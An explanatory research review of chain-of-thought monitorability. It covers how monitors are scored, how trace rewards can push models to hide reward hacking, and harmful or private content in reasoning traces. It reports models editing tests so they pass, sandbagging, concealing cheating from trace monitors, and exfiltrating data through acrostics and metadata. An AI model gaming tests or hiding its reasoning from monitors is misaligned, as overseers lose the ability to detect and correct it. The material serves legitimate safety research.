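# Competing pressures on chain-of-thought and what they cost in monitorability

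## What monitoring a chain of thought depends on, and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer or takes an action. These written steps are called its chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace may contain thousands of words of trial calculations and corrections before a one-line answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the trace for signs that the model is misbehaving, for instance by cheating on a task or deceiving its user. Another language model, called the CoT monitor, usually does this reading. When it flags a case, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely.

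Monitoring works only while the trace contains the evidence and the monitor can understand it. Developers have reasons to alter the trace. Users may see it, every word takes computing time, and the model might do some of the work faster without writing it down. Changes made for any of these reasons can remove something the monitor needs.

### How training shapes the trace

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of it written by people. Developers then turn it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and each attempt consists of a trace and an answer. A grader scores the answer; it may be a program that runs tests on code or compares a number with the known solution. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make everything in the high-scoring attempts more probable, including the trace. When the grader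 scores only the answer, the method is called outcome-based reinforcement learning. It reinforces reasoning that tends to lead to good answers, regardless of how that reasoning reads.

A trace can contain things that the answer leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It compares the trace with the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its internal layers. Training shapes both only through what they contribute to the answer. An answer that openly revealed cheating would score badly, but a plan to cheat in the trace carries no such penalty and may be useful. The paper's examples of what traces contain include "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and an agent's remark that it was transferring money because a website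 had instructed it to.

Chat models of the previous generation also produced chains of thought when a user asked them to think step by step. That text was part of the reply, so it was trained to look helpful and harmless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) draws this contrast too, and describes a reasoning model's trace as a private space where training doesn't penalize any thoughts. This is only approximately right, because the same weights write the trace and the answer, so training that scores only answers can still change the trace, an effect usually called spillover. Korbak and colleagues also warn that enough outcome-based training might let the trace drift away from readable English, since such training depends so little on human-written text.

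### Necessity and propensity

A model may write down its reasoning because it cannot do the task otherwise, or because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues call these reasons necessity and propensity.

Models need a chain of thought for long calculations because of how the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier language models, works. A transformer produces each token (a word or a piece of one) by passing numbers upward through a fixed stack of layers. Later positions in the text can draw on what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only as a written token. A model with eighty layers can therefore carry out at most eighty layers' worth of sequential steps before it has to write a token and start again from the bottom. For any longer calculation, the chain of thought serves as working memory. The architecture doesn't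 require that memory to be in plain English, and Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to the language habits models learn from human text in their first phase of training. They use the term "externalized reasoning property" to mean that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand it.

Propensity covers the easier cases, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. Suppose a model could answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, but its trace mentions that the user seems to favour option B. That sentence would help a monitor detect flattery, even though the model didn't need it to answer.

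Necessity and propensity can each disappear without the other. Necessity shrinks when a model can do more in its activations and no longer has to write out steps that a weaker model did. A new architecture that loops its internal computation could also lift the limit on depth directly. Neither change requires any pressure on the trace. Propensity can disappear while the model's abilities stay the same. For example, a length penalty discourages optional sentences, and a model that has information about being monitored may omit them.

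Necessity and propensity also support different conclusions. If a harmful plan is too long to work out without writing, a readable trace with no plan in it is some evidence that there was no plan. If the model writes its reasoning out only from habit and could reason without doing so, such a trace shows very little. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity. They also leave open whether the gravest harms need long reasoning. They think it likely for sabotage, or for a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, because both require planning and avoiding detection. It is less likely for a single bad action by a system that people already trust with high stakes. Even on a hard task, the trace might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

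Propensity and necessity both seem to have weakened in at least one current model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers safety tests of the company's flagship model, reports lower monitorability for it than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the fall comes from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. OpenAI attributes this to reductions in both propensity and necessity. Most of the gap closes at longer trace lengths, though monitorability is still lower in a few environments.

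### Three ways to test a monitor

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about the behaviour of an agent, the model being monitored. The property is often a form of misbehaviour, but it can be harmless, such as whether the model relied on a particular hint. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a weak monitor can struggle to follow an agent that a strong one follows easily. It also depends on what the monitor may read, so OpenAI runs its tests with monitors that see only the trace, only the actions and final outputs, or everything.

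Any such test needs to establish what the agent did without assuming the trace is accurate. OpenAI's suite of 13 evaluations across 24 task environments does this in three ways.

In an intervention test, the experimenters change something in the agent's input and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, they might ask the same question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the agent's answers, the monitor should be able to find evidence of the hint's influence in the trace. GPT-6 Astra did poorly on one such test, a set of health queries concerning a patient's opinion. The intervention shifted the distribution of the model's answers, but the rationale in the trace looked independent of the intervention, so the monitor had little evidence of its influence.

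A process test uses problems that can be solved in very few ways. Human experts list these ways in advance, for example by identifying the theorems a mathematics problem requires. The monitor then has to identify the steps the agent took.

An outcome-property test relies on output that the experimenters can check directly. In a coding task, they may be able to tell reliably whether the agent reward hacked, meaning that it gamed the tests instead of writing a working program. They then ask whether the monitor finds signs that the agent intended to game the tests.

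Across almost all of these settings, OpenAI found that monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and outputs. OpenAI's models were very monitorable in general but scored very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is visible.

### The score, and what can distort it

OpenAI summarises each test in a number called g-mean², the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it does not flag. If an agent cheats in 100 runs and behaves in another 100, a monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

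Because g-mean² multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate, a monitor can't score well by giving the same answer every time. If an agent cheats in 5% of its runs, a monitor that never flags a run is right 95% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0 because it detects no cheating. A monitor that flags every run also scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

The product does not show which kind of error the monitor makes. A true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.9 give the same 0.72 as the reverse. The product also does not account for how common the misbehaviour is, which matters a great deal in deployment. If 10 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, the monitor from the example catches 8 of them and raises 999 false alarms. With the rates reversed, it catches 9 and raises 1,998. Whether a developer can tolerate that many false alarms depends on what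 happens after a run is flagged. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful if the response to a flag is merely to have the model try again.

Chance can also produce misleading scores, especially in intervention tests. OpenAI estimates the effect of an intervention by sampling the agent 30 times without it and 30 times with it, then subtracting the first rate of the behaviour from the second (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). If an agent picks option B in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 21 of 30 with it, the rates are 0.2 and 0.7 and the effect is 0.5. Some of those 21 answers would have been B anyway, so it would be unfair to expect a monitor to trace all of them to the hint. The scoring allows for this by dividing the effect by the rate under the intervention, which here gives 0.5 / 0.7, or about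 0.71.

When the true effect is zero, roughly half of cases will still show a small positive difference by chance, and the monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that never existed. This happened late in one of OpenAI's training runs, when monitorability appeared to drop on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the drop was noise. Guan and colleagues now split the samples for each problem, using one part to check whether the effect is large enough to count (more than 1.96 standard errors) and the other to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems show a detectable effect, OpenAI reports no result. On the sandbagging test, this rule removes everything from about training step 600 onward.

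A real difference in scores can also have causes other than one agent being more revealing. In OpenAI's example from ShadeArena, where the agent carries out a hidden side task, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor could see only actions. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra scored higher because it hid them more clumsily, usually in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics, captions and image metadata. In a set of coding tasks, the earlier model lost points because its honest traces contained temporary hacks that looked suspicious to the monitor, though the model later reverted them.

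These tests need misbehaviour to detect, so they also become harder to use as alignment improves. A model that misbehaves less often, or that behaves well because it recognises a test, leaves fewer cases to score. OpenAI can use tests of ordinary reasoning instead, such as the mathematics problems, but says it is an open question how well those predict failures in real use.

### Faithfulness and legibility

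Much of the earlier research on chains of thought studied faithfulness rather than monitorability. A faithful trace accurately represents the computation that led to the answer. Experiments have repeatedly found traces that leave out something that influenced the model, and some readers concluded that monitoring was useless. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues against that conclusion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the trace holds enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and found that it might. Recording every cognitive step is a very demanding standard, and METR prefers to think of the trace more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as the model's account of itself.

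Guan and colleagues give a simple example of a trace that is not strictly faithful but can still be monitored. An agent doing long multiplication knows that 2 × 2 = 4 and skips that step in its trace. A monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the work without difficulty.

Faithfulness is also very hard to measure, because it requires comparing the trace with an independent view of the model's internal reasoning. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures legibility and coverage instead. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model scores each from 0 to 4. The two are independent, so a trace in a foreign language scores 0 for legibility but can still score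 4 for coverage if a translation contains every step.

On this measure, five reasoning models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. But Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored only correct answers to difficult questions, where the model most needs its trace. Their results are good evidence that necessary reasoning was readable in those models, but they provide little evidence about behaviour that a model can manage without writing, which is where GPT-6 Astra's short traces cause problems.

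A monitor can still misjudge a trace that is readable and largely faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three open-weight models look for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal linked to identifying a vulnerability changed one model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection with the computation. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the trace, the answer and a reference solution, and asked for a grade of correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grades 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case the jury accepted a claim that a hidden null character, the byte that marks the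 end of a string in C, would cause a memory overflow. The overflow cannot happen, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at that character.

The internal evidence here is modest, and grading a technical argument is harder than noticing a stated plan to cheat, so the result should not be read as a failure rate for monitors of misbehaviour. It does establish that a monitor can have access to the reasoning without being able to judge it. Li and colleagues also report the opposite case, using questions that carried a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. However, a rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the result does not show that reading the trace helped.

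### Four pressures on the trace

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers happen to train models now. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also warns that "technical and commercial pressures" could remove this way of seeing a model's reasoning. Together, the two sources describe four pressures.

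One pressure comes from showing users the raw trace. Users can then spot and report problems, but the developer gains legal and reputational reasons to train the trace to look safe. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing it. The Forum avoids recommending public disclosure so that developers don't face outside demands to sanitise the text. It also asks developers, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice".

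Cost creates pressure to shorten the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues mention that penalizing its length might lead a model to skip important steps. OpenAI also lists limits on reasoning time and tokens as incentives for a model to reason less. The Forum's brief does not discuss length.

Developers may also want the trace to follow rules of style and policy, such as using valid steps, writing in a certain manner and avoiding offensive content. Enforcing these rules is a form of process supervision, which rewards the reasoning itself as well as the result. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of process supervision would substantially improve a model's alignment. The Forum allows that future research may favour process supervision even if it reduces monitorability.

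The remaining pressure is toward latent reasoning, in which a model carries out many steps in internal vectors without writing them down. Korbak and colleagues note that such a model might not need to verbalise any of its thoughts. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, until methods for interpreting a model's internals provide similar insight.

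## What happens when a reward is computed from the trace

A developer who wants traces to be polite, short or consistent with a style guide can add a term to the reward that depends on the text of the trace. Another model might score the trace for tone, or the training program might subtract a small amount for every token. Training then affects the trace directly, as well as indirectly through the reward for the answer.

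In experiments, some rewards of this kind have badly damaged monitoring and others have left it intact. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a framework for predicting which result to expect before training starts. It splits the total reward into two parts:

total reward = output reward + trace reward

The output reward depends only on the final output, for example on whether a program passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of what the code does). The trace reward depends only on the words in the trace. One example is a penalty whenever a CoT monitor detects the model reasoning about how to cheat the tests.

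A model can earn the output reward only by doing something that makes the tests pass, so that reward acts on the computation behind the answer. The trace reward acts on the wording, and it is just as high when the trace describes a computation the model didn't run. A model can therefore earn it by changing what it does or by changing only what it writes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that on some set of coding tasks an honest fix passes the tests in 1 attempt out of 10, while tampering with the tests succeeds in 9 out of 10. Passing the tests earns 1 point, and the monitor deducts 1 point from any attempt whose trace mentions tampering. On average, an honest attempt then scores 0.1, open tampering scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and tampering without mentioning it scores 0.9. The penalty makes open tampering score lower than honest work, as the developer intended, but tampering without mentioning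 it still scores highest.

Silent tampering may still take a while to appear. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that turns up among the model's attempts, and a model that nearly always writes down its plans will seldom tamper silently at first.

### When the two rewards conflict

The framework classifies each pair of output and trace rewards as in conflict, orthogonal or aligned.

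The trace reward and the output reward conflict if text that earns a high trace reward cannot describe the computation needed for a high output reward. The standard example is a penalty for mentioning cheating when a model has to cheat to pass the tests, because an accurate trace would mention the cheating and lose points. The framework predicts that monitorability will fall when the rewards conflict in this way.

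The rewards are orthogonal if some text earns a high trace reward and also accurately describes the computation needed for a high output reward. A reward for writing entirely in capital letters is orthogonal, since the model can still write in capitals that it is about to hack the unit tests. The framework predicts that orthogonal rewards will not change monitorability.

The rewards are aligned if writing a trace that earns a high trace reward necessarily makes the model do computation that improves its output reward. A grader that penalises flawed steps and rewards sound derivations might align them, because a model that writes a sound derivation is more likely to reach the right answer. Process supervision aims for this kind of reward. The framework predicts that monitorability will improve when the rewards are aligned.

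These definitions apply to a pair of rewards in a particular task, so the same trace reward can be harmless in one task and damaging in another. For example, a penalty for mentioning test tampering does no harm where tampering is impossible, but it conflicts with the output reward on a task that the model can pass only by tampering. A large set of coding problems will probably include some that the model can solve honestly and some that it can't, and the mix will change as the model improves.

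The definition of orthogonal rewards also requires only that a suitable text exists, not that the model will write it. For that, the framework relies on the observation that current models reason in human language and, on difficult problems, tend to include all the critical steps. It assumes that traces start out transparent and is used to identify what could make them less so. It focuses on cases where the model does essential work in the trace, and it doesn't imply that traces always match the internal computation.

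### Coin flips and backdoors

The Google DeepMind researchers tested the framework in two environments. In the first, a coding task, they monitored for reasoning about a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets someone bypass a program's security. In the second, the model had to follow a sequence of coin flips and work out the final state, and they monitored for reasoning about coins. They optimised models against different pairs of rewards. Some experiments used full reinforcement learning, and others used in-context reinforcement learning, in which the weights stay fixed and the model adapts to feedback in its prompt.

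The coin-flip task shows how a conflict can arise when nobody is trying to suppress a topic. A model following a long series of flips has to record the coin's state after each one. An ordinary trace might say that the coin starts on heads and that the first flip turns it to tails, but each sentence uses tokens. Under a length penalty that conflicted with the task, the model used abbreviations that left a reader unable to tell unambiguously what it was reasoning about. It still had to write something down because the trace was its working memory, but the notes only had to be usable by the model itself.

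In both environments, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. This is stronger evidence that conflicting rewards reduce monitorability than that aligned rewards improve it, since the main finding about aligned rewards is that they caused no drop.

Conflicting rewards were also significantly harder to optimise. The researchers attribute this to the models' strong initial tendency to write what they are doing, which training has to overcome. They think this helps explain why some earlier studies put pressure on traces and saw no obfuscation. If so, when a study finds no obfuscation, the rewards may have been compatible, or they may have conflicted but training hadn't yet gone far enough. Training for longer would be justified only if the rewards were compatible.

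The evidence comes from two small tasks, and the people who devised the categories also sorted the rewards into them. Real training mixes many tasks and graders, so its rewards will be harder to sort.

### OpenAI's experiment with penalising talk of cheating

The best-known example of conflicting rewards predates the framework. It comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues), which OpenAI published in 2025. At the time, many researchers regarded supervising the reasoning itself as the safer way to train, and the research organisation Ought had described process supervision as "safety by construction". The paper gave reasons to doubt that view.

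OpenAI first tested monitoring alone. While it trained what was then its most advanced reasoning model on coding tasks, the weaker GPT-4o checked that model's work for cheating. The model in training found two tricks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. A monitor with access to the trace as well as the actions caught 95% of these hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor with access only to actions and outputs. The gap was largest for the early exit, where the detection rates were 93% and 40%.

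A developer with a monitor this accurate might hope that penalising the intentions to cheat it detects would also stop the cheating. To test this, Baker and colleagues trained a smaller model, which they describe as non-frontier, in the same kind of environment. Each task was a small codebase with some failing tests, and the model earned its reward by making all the tests pass.

The researchers needed a way to detect cheating that did not rely on the model's trace, so they left an easy exploit in place. The model could edit the tests and the testing software, although its instructions prohibited this. They counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program, but the researchers found by inspection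 that editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

The researchers first rewarded the model only for passing the tests. Cheating rose steadily and was explicit in the trace. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace caught almost every case. The researchers then changed the reward to require that an attempt both pass the tests and avoid triggering the monitor. This is stricter than adding a penalty to a score, because an attempt that triggered the monitor failed the requirement however good the code was.

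Throughout training, the model given the new reward produced more genuine solutions and cheated less overall than the one trained only to pass the tests. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the model considers a few fixes and plans to check certain functions. It then edits a test so that the test passes trivially.

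The framework explains both parts of this result. When the model could solve a problem honestly, it could pass both the tests and the monitor with a truthful trace, so the penalty favoured honest solutions. When it could pass the tests only by cheating, it lost the reward if its trace was truthful and kept it if the trace was misleading.

### Light and heavy optimisation

A developer can also use a monitor without training against it. In rejection sampling, the model produces an answer, the monitor checks the trace, and the model tries again if the monitor flags it. The weights don't change, so the model never learns what the monitor flags. Baker and colleagues compared training against the monitor with rejection sampling that allowed up to 32 attempts per problem.

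Early in training, the model trained against the monitor solved more problems honestly than the ordinary model with rejection sampling, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating began to rise quickly, while cheating among the ordinary model's accepted answers stayed low. But by the middle of training, the ordinary model cheated so often and so openly that rejection sampling frequently found no acceptable answer in 32 attempts.

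A developer could train against the monitor for a while and stop before the hidden cheating starts, but knowing when to stop requires an independent measure of cheating. The experimenters had one, but a developer training on many kinds of task usually doesn't. The trace monitor can't take its place, since fewer alerts could mean less cheating or better concealment.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept what they call a monitorability tax. The developer avoids putting strong direct pressure on the trace and accepts, for example, a slightly less capable model or more expensive inference (the computation used to run the model). In the researchers' own experiment, light training against the monitor produced more honest solutions, so a developer who rules out that training gives up those solutions as part of the tax.

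The hidden cheating was simple. Editing one test takes little planning, and a monitor that saw the model's actions could have spotted it, but the monitor in this experiment saw only the trace. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, but they expected this protection to weaken as models learned to do more without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's short and sometimes empty traces suggest that this concern has become more pressing since 2025. The experiment shows that a trace penalty can make a model's trace stop reflecting what it does. How serious a hidden plan could be depends on how much the model can do without the trace.

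### A small training run at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's new frontier model, provides more recent evidence. Section 3.4.5.2 analyses an existing small run that put direct pressure on a model's thoughts and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the section's main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

According to the passage that Cheng quotes, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in relative terms during training, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, even though the solution features suggested an increase.

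In Google's experiment, the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its trace rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. The other 63.6% still left some sign in the trace, so monitorability fell much less than in OpenAI's experiment, where the monitor ended up catching almost nothing. The two results are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI measured how often a particular monitor flagged hacks, while Google measured how often the model mentioned them.

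Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the thoughts, presumably from whatever was assigning the reward. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, and Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline in the first run. The comparison is useful because training can change a model's vocabulary for other reasons. It is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased, since that can happen under output rewards alone, as it did in OpenAI's baseline. A single pair of small runs also can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

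*Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's long commentary on Google's safety documents, quotes the company as saying of its production models that "we avoid training directly against our monitors". Google says it also avoids using the monitors' outputs as a training signal. Its stated reason is to preserve monitoring, and it encourages other developers to protect the transparency of reasoning.

The statement covers Google's monitors, and a grader that scored the trace for tone or formatting would not obviously count as one. "Avoid" is also weaker than a promise never to do it. Google does use what its monitors find to harden its training environments, which means removing the flaws that make cheating possible. Baker and colleagues describe a mild version of the same risk in this practice. If developers fix only the exploits that a trace monitor catches, exploits that leave no mark in the trace survive and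 continue to earn rewards. They had found no evidence of this in their own training. The commentator thezvi likewise thinks that practices like Google's don't seem to have exerted enough pressure to do meaningful damage, and that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons, including what models can now do without a chain of thought.

### What happens without a reward on the trace

Monitorability can also rise or fall when the developer doesn't reward the trace, and these changes can be mistaken for effects of a trace reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with rewards only for accuracy and response format. Earlier researchers had noticed that monitorability often improves early in such training with no apparent tradeoff, which is the "free gift" of the title.

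The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or combinations of these. Instruction-following tasks require the model to obey explicit constraints on its reply. The main evaluations were intervention tests with hints, scored by g-mean². The table shows how that score changed, averaged over both models on science, code and general questions.

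| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and scores then levelled off. The first column somewhat overstates the early gain because it records the best score in the first 300 steps, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative. Science training gave the smallest average gain, and for Qwen3-4B it reduced monitorability slightly on science questions and significantly on code.

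Training on instruction-following data improved monitorability even when it came late. Xiong and colleagues took models that had trained for 600 steps on everything else and gave them 600 more steps of instruction following. The peak monitorability score reached 0.64 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.54 for training without instruction-following data. For the smaller DeepSeek model, the scores were 0.57 and 0.42. Among models that had not trained on such data, skill at following instructions had a weak or even negative correlation with monitorability, so the skill alone was not enough to produce the gain. The correlation between general capability and monitorability changed sign between models and subjects.

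The difficulty of the training problems also affected the scores. The DeepSeek model averaged 0.39 across the tests after 400 steps on easy mathematics problems, compared with 0.21 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved hard problems too rarely for training to produce consistent patterns of reasoning. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the average score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although the model's performance improved slightly. The limit did not reward shorter traces within it, so this result is not direct evidence that length penalties are safe.

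In these tests, traces became less monitorable as the questions got harder. This is compatible with the idea that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, because the tests measure whether the trace reveals the use of a hint, and copying a hint requires no long calculation. A model that can't solve the problem may rely on the hint without saying so.

It is also unclear how much of the free improvement comes from the reasoning having more influence on the answer. Xiong and colleagues examined attention, which transformers use to draw on earlier text. Higher monitorability was associated with more attention to the prompt and less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model could score well by attending closely to the question, even if its reasoning contributed little to the answer. The researchers also altered the conclusion of a trace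 and checked whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with g-mean², which is partly reassuring, but for the smaller model, agreement varied considerably between subjects.

If a developer adds a trace reward and monitorability rises by 0.1, the rise might have happened anyway. It might even have been larger without the reward. To find out, the developer needs a second run with the same model and data but no trace reward.

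### A test for a proposed trace reward

Before training, a developer can use the framework to ask whether the model could receive the full trace reward while truthfully describing its use of whatever strategy earns the most from the output grader, even one the developer would not want.

A developer can test a proposed trace grader by listing the strategies that would earn output reward in a given environment, including known exploits, then writing an honest trace for each and grading it. If honest traces of the exploits score as well as those of proper work, the trace reward is orthogonal to the output reward for those strategies. If they score lower, the two rewards conflict wherever the exploit earns output reward.

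A penalty for swearing would normally not discourage a model from disclosing a plan to cheat, because the model can state the plan in polite language. A grader that scores how trustworthy the reasoning looks probably would, because it would mark down an honest account of tampering even if its instructions never mention tampering. For a length penalty, the developer can check whether a readable account of the steps needed for the longest tasks fits within the length that the penalty favours, a check that the coin-flip model failed.

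A claim that a reward is aligned needs more support. The grader must be able to tell a sound derivation from one that only looks sound, or the model can earn the trace reward with persuasive errors. In Li and colleagues' study, a language-model jury accepted a memory overflow that did not exist, so it would not have met this requirement.

If a reward passes a check on paper, the developer can try two short runs, one with the trace reward and one without, on tasks where cheating is detectable from the output alone, and compare the share of detected cheating that the trace fails to reveal. The number of alerts and the frequency of suspicious words are unreliable measures because both can fall while cheating increases. Short runs may also end before obfuscation appears, because conflicting rewards take longer to learn, so the developer needs to keep measuring during the full run. The developer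 also needs to update the list of strategies as the model finds new ones, because a trace reward that was harmless before such a discovery can conflict with the output reward afterwards. OpenAI's model, for example, found exploits during training that its developers then had to patch.

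## Training traces to be safe to show: harmful content and personal data

A raw trace can be unfit to show even when the final answer is acceptable. A model may work through a dangerous request before refusing it, copy a patient's record from its prompt, or write down a guess that it later drops. Developers who want to display the trace, or who release a model whose trace anyone can read, therefore have a reason to train the trace itself. Researchers have measured harmful content and leaked personal data in traces in some detail, but they have seldom checked how this training affects monitoring.

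### Dangerous reasoning before a refusal

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, gives a typical example. When asked for ways to evade drug detection, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote detailed strategies in its trace and then refused to help.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in DeepSeek's R1 family of models. They used 310 requests that violate usage policies, from the StrongREJECT test set, and 250 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. Jailbreak prompts disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. A safety classifier then judged each trace and each answer separately.

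| Trace | Answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |

On StrongREJECT, 63.5% of the answers were safe, but more than a third of those safe answers followed an unsafe trace. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed these cases. The shares are approximate because the classifier agreed with human labels 88% of the time in a pilot study.

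A larger comparison found the same pattern but a much smaller average difference. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 models. Two language models scored every trace and answer on twenty safety principles, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. Traces scored worse than answers on average in all 15 models, but the largest gap, for Gemini-Pro-3.1, was only 0.028 points. Most prompts produced nothing serious, and the severe cases were concentrated in a few small models. The figures for closed models may be less reliable, because many providers don't release the raw trace.

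### Personal data in the scratchpad

Personal data turns up in traces far more often. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested models acting as personal assistants. Each prompt contained an invented user's profile, a situation such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about one item in the profile, such as the user's age. The model had to decide whether sharing that item was appropriate. The researchers also instructed it to use placeholders for personal details in its reasoning.

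The eight reasoning models almost always ignored the instruction to use placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used them most, in about 5% of its traces. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained private data. In a sample of these leaks, about three quarters were simple recollection. For example, when asked about the user's age, the model wrote the age down before deciding whether to share it.

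Longer reasoning led models to reveal less private data in their answers but to use it more often in their traces. Green and colleagues forced three models to extend their reasoning from 175 tokens to 1,050. The answers' privacy score rose by almost 10 percentage points, and the share of traces that used private data rose by about 12 points.

A trace can also reveal personal data about people other than the user. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models three synthetic records in settings such as a hospital's patient portal. One record belonged to the logged-in user, and the instructions prohibited sharing the other two in any form. In four families of models that can reason before answering, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected data in the trace but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning reduced the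 share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected data from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then leaked it in the trace, the answer or both. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

Researchers have done less to measure unchecked claims. Traces contain some because reasoning involves trying out ideas and rejecting some of them, and a reader who stops halfway could take a rejected idea as fact. Misinformation was the highest-scoring category across traces and answers in *Chain of Risk*. But that study took its prompts from collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, so developers can't use the result to estimate how often an ordinary trace misleads its reader.

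### Fine-tuning on traces that pass a filter

One way to make traces safer is to train the model on examples of safe ones. Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 harmful and benign prompts from WildJailbreak and had a 70-billion-parameter R1 model write five responses to each. They kept a prompt only if the classifier judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train two smaller R1 models to imitate the resulting 40,000 examples, each of which included a trace and an answer.

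The share of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 53.4% for the 7B model and from 46.6% to 62.3% for the 8B model. On WildJailbreak, the gains were about 12 and 14 points. The models mostly kept their mathematics and coding ability. Training on safe GPT-3.5 responses without traces raised the safety scores above 95% but lowered the 7B model's score on one coding benchmark from 39.3% to 14.5%.

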